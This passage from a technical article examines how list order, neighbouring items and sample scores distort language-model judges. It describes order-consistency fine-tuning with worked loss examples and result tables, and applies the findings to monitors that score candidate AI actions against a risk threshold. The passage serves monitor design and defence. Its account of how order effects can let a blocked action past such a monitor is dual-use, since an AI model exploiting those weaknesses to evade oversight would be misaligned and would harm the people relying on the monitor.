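where *p* is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, *n* is that of the best wrong answer, and *m* is the gap the model should reach. If *m* is 1 and the correct answer leads by 0.4, the loss is 0.6, and it reaches zero only when the lead is 1. After training on one set of questions, the model did better on a second set in the order-free format than the untrained model had done when a correct answer in either of two orders counted.

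These methods don't automatically work with every way of reading scores. Frohmann and colleagues added PINE, another attention change meant to remove position bias, to their untrained Qwen3-4B scorer. On one collection, ranking quality fell by 0.122, and the share of pairs whose ranking reversed when the documents were reordered rose by 11 percentage points. The patched model worked normally with one document per prompt, so the failure came from the altered attention between documents.

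Developers who use a commercial model through its provider usually can't change the attention mask. Those who run an open-weight model can, but they can also put each action in a separate prompt and reuse the stored instructions with little extra computation. This separates the actions just as well without changing the model, so restricted attention is worth the engineering mainly where handling many separate requests is a burden.

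### Training for consistency

Training can reduce order effects while leaving the actions in view of each other. Frohmann and colleagues developed a method they call order-consistency fine-tuning. For each training list, the model scores the same items in *N* shuffled orders, and training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = mean over items of (s₁ − y)² + λ × mean over items and orders of (sᵢ − s̄)²

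In the first term, s₁ is an item's score in the first order and *y* is its target score. By default, the target is the score the same model gave the item before training, when it scored each list once. This term keeps the scores tied to relevance. In the second term, sᵢ is the item's score in order *i* and s̄ is its average score over the *N* orders, so the term is the variance that reordering causes. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. Frohmann and colleagues used λ = 5 and two orders for search results.

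Suppose an action has a target of 6.5 and the model scores it 6 in the first order and 5 in the second. The first term is (6.5 − 6)² = 0.25. Both scores are 0.5 from their average, so the variance is also 0.25, and the loss is 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.5. If the model instead scored the action 5.5 in both orders, the first term would be 1 and the variance zero, giving a lower loss of 1. The loss is lowest, at zero, when both scores are 6.5. With a threshold of 6, an action scored 5.5 in both orders would get through every time.

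Without the first term, a model could reach zero loss by giving every action the same score. If λ is zero, the method is ordinary fine-tuning on the target scores.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, with the overlap for search results and the two later decisions described above (a second model's answer and the choice of the best and worst response). Every row except the second uses one order.

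| Method | Overlap after reordering | Answers changed | Best–worst pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.439 | 22% | 88% |
| No training, ten orders averaged | 0.707 | 16% | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.656 | 18% | 87% |
| Targets averaged over ten orders | 0.743 | 15% | 72% |
| DebiasFirst | 0.759 | 16% | 72% |
| Shuffled copies, no consistency term | 0.760 | 16% | 71% |
| Order-consistency fine-tuning | 0.835 | 13% | 66% |

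By the same conversion as before, an overlap of 0.835 means that another shuffle would drop about 9% of the kept passages, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39% without training. The five trained versions differed by at most 0.010 in ranking quality, so a developer who compared only ranking quality would have no reason to prefer the most stable one.

Training on shuffled copies exposes the model to different orders but doesn't penalise disagreement between them. It achieved about two thirds of the improvement in ranking stability that order-consistency fine-tuning achieved over ordinary fine-tuning. DebiasFirst also weights the examples to offset position bias, but the weighting had no measurable benefit in this test. Averaging the targets over ten orders did about as well as shuffled copies, but the labelling takes ten passes instead of one. Another method, in which the model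 learns from a running average of its own weights, achieved 71% of the improvement but made the second model's answers less accurate.

Most of the work comes before deployment. Training used about 30,000 queries with about three million scored passages and took about 90 GPU-hours. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as in ordinary fine-tuning because the model scores every list twice. Far less data can be enough for stability. With 1,000 queries, order-consistency fine-tuning gave more stable rankings than fine-tuning on averaged targets did with 30,000. Once trained, the model needs only one pass. Averaging its outputs over ten orders still raised its overlap from 0.832 to 0.950, so a system can use both remedies for borderline cases.

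Order-consistency fine-tuning also reduced some membership effects, although its training did not include changes to which passages were listed. When Frohmann and colleagues replaced one of the 100 passages and kept the order of the rest, the top ten changed for 65% of queries after ordinary fine-tuning and for 36% after order-consistency fine-tuning. Scores were still unstable when the researchers renamed the labels attached to the passages. Adding a penalty for disagreement between labels helped, which suggests that developers have to train against each kind of variation separately. A penalty for disagreement between prompts with different sample scores might reduce anchoring in the same way, but this is untested.

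Training of this kind reduces order effects but may not eliminate them. It also doesn't constrain the average score over orders so, like averaging, it can't correct an error that a neighbouring action causes in every order. If the targets came from the model itself, the error wouldn't show up in the loss. Targets from people would be safer for risk scores. Nobody has yet tried the method on actions.

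### When seeing the other items helps

Rating actions together in a list has benefits besides lower cost, so isolating them is not an easy choice. Frohmann and colleagues measured those benefits by running their consistency-trained scorers on each item alone and with others in the prompt.

| Items scored | Gain in ranking quality from sharing a prompt |
|---|---|
| Answers to mathematics problems (PPE-MATH) | +0.096 |
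| Answers to knowledge questions (PPE MMLU-Pro) | +0.074 |
| Passages that help to answer a question | +0.043 |
| General responses (RewardBench-2) | +0.020 |
| General responses (Nectar) | +0.006 |
| Search results | 0.000 |
| Adversarial response comparisons (RM-Bench) | −0.040 |

To find where the gain on passages came from, the researchers replaced an item's neighbours with unrelated text of the same length. The neighbours' content accounted for +0.048, prompt length and the item's position for +0.003, and the longer answer template for −0.008. Each question needed two passages, so one passage could show why another was useful. In mathematics, seeing several attempts at the same problem may help the model locate an error in one of them.

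Like those attempts, candidate actions all respond to one situation, and one candidate can reveal a fact that bears on another. But the loss on RM-Bench shows that comparison can also mislead. A second model, Gemma-E4B, also gained on mathematics and lost on RM-Bench. No test has shown whether risk scoring is closer to mathematics or to RM-Bench.

A model can keep part of the benefit of lists even when it scores items one at a time. Frohmann and colleagues trained models to score single search results, using target scores that a teacher model had produced either in lists or one at a time. Models trained on the list scores did better on 17 of 18 collections, by 0.029 on average. A developer could therefore use lists to prepare training data and still rate each action alone afterwards. But on mathematics and knowledge answers, the two kinds of target scores worked almost equally well, so there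 the model needs the other answers in its input to get the benefit.

In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, lists also helped the four larger models separate harmful comments from harmless ones, mainly by reducing ties. Fewer ties improve a ranking, but they don't help when applying a threshold if the tied comments all belong on the same side of it. Lists didn't consistently improve results on student answers, where the change in AUROC ranged from −0.021 to +0.035.

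Human labels sometimes matched the majority of 15 lists rather than the single-item score, so the single-item score is not necessarily correct. Xie and Alanwar also found that rewording the single-item prompt changed how often it disagreed with that majority by up to 4.5 percentage points. If a list rating agrees with the single-item rating, the list has not changed the decision. When they disagree, only human labels can show which decision was better.

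A system can also use both layouts. The judge can rate each candidate alone to apply the threshold, and a second prompt can then list the permitted candidates together to choose the best. An order effect in the second step might lead to a worse choice, but it could not let a blocked action through.

### Matching the remedy to the effect

| Remedy | Slot and order | Membership | Earlier scores in the list | Sample score in the instructions |
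|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each action alone | removed | removed | removed | remains |
| Restricted attention, with each score inside its action's block | removed | removed | removed | remains |
| Set-based prompting, with scores written at the end | removed for the actions' texts | remains | remains | remains |
| Same placeholder in every score slot | remains | remains | removed | remains |
| Order-consistency fine-tuning | reduced | reduced | untested | untested |
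| Two worked reference points | untested | untested | untested | may add an anchor |

Rating each action alone is the best-supported choice when actions are ambiguous and the threshold is fixed, because it needs no access to the model's internals and keeps the actions separate without relying on training to generalise. Order-consistency fine-tuning suits a developer who controls the model and has evidence that comparing actions improves the scores.

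The problem in the last column needs a separate remedy, which requires the least extra work of all. A prompt can describe the output format as "an integer from 0 to 10" without showing an example score.
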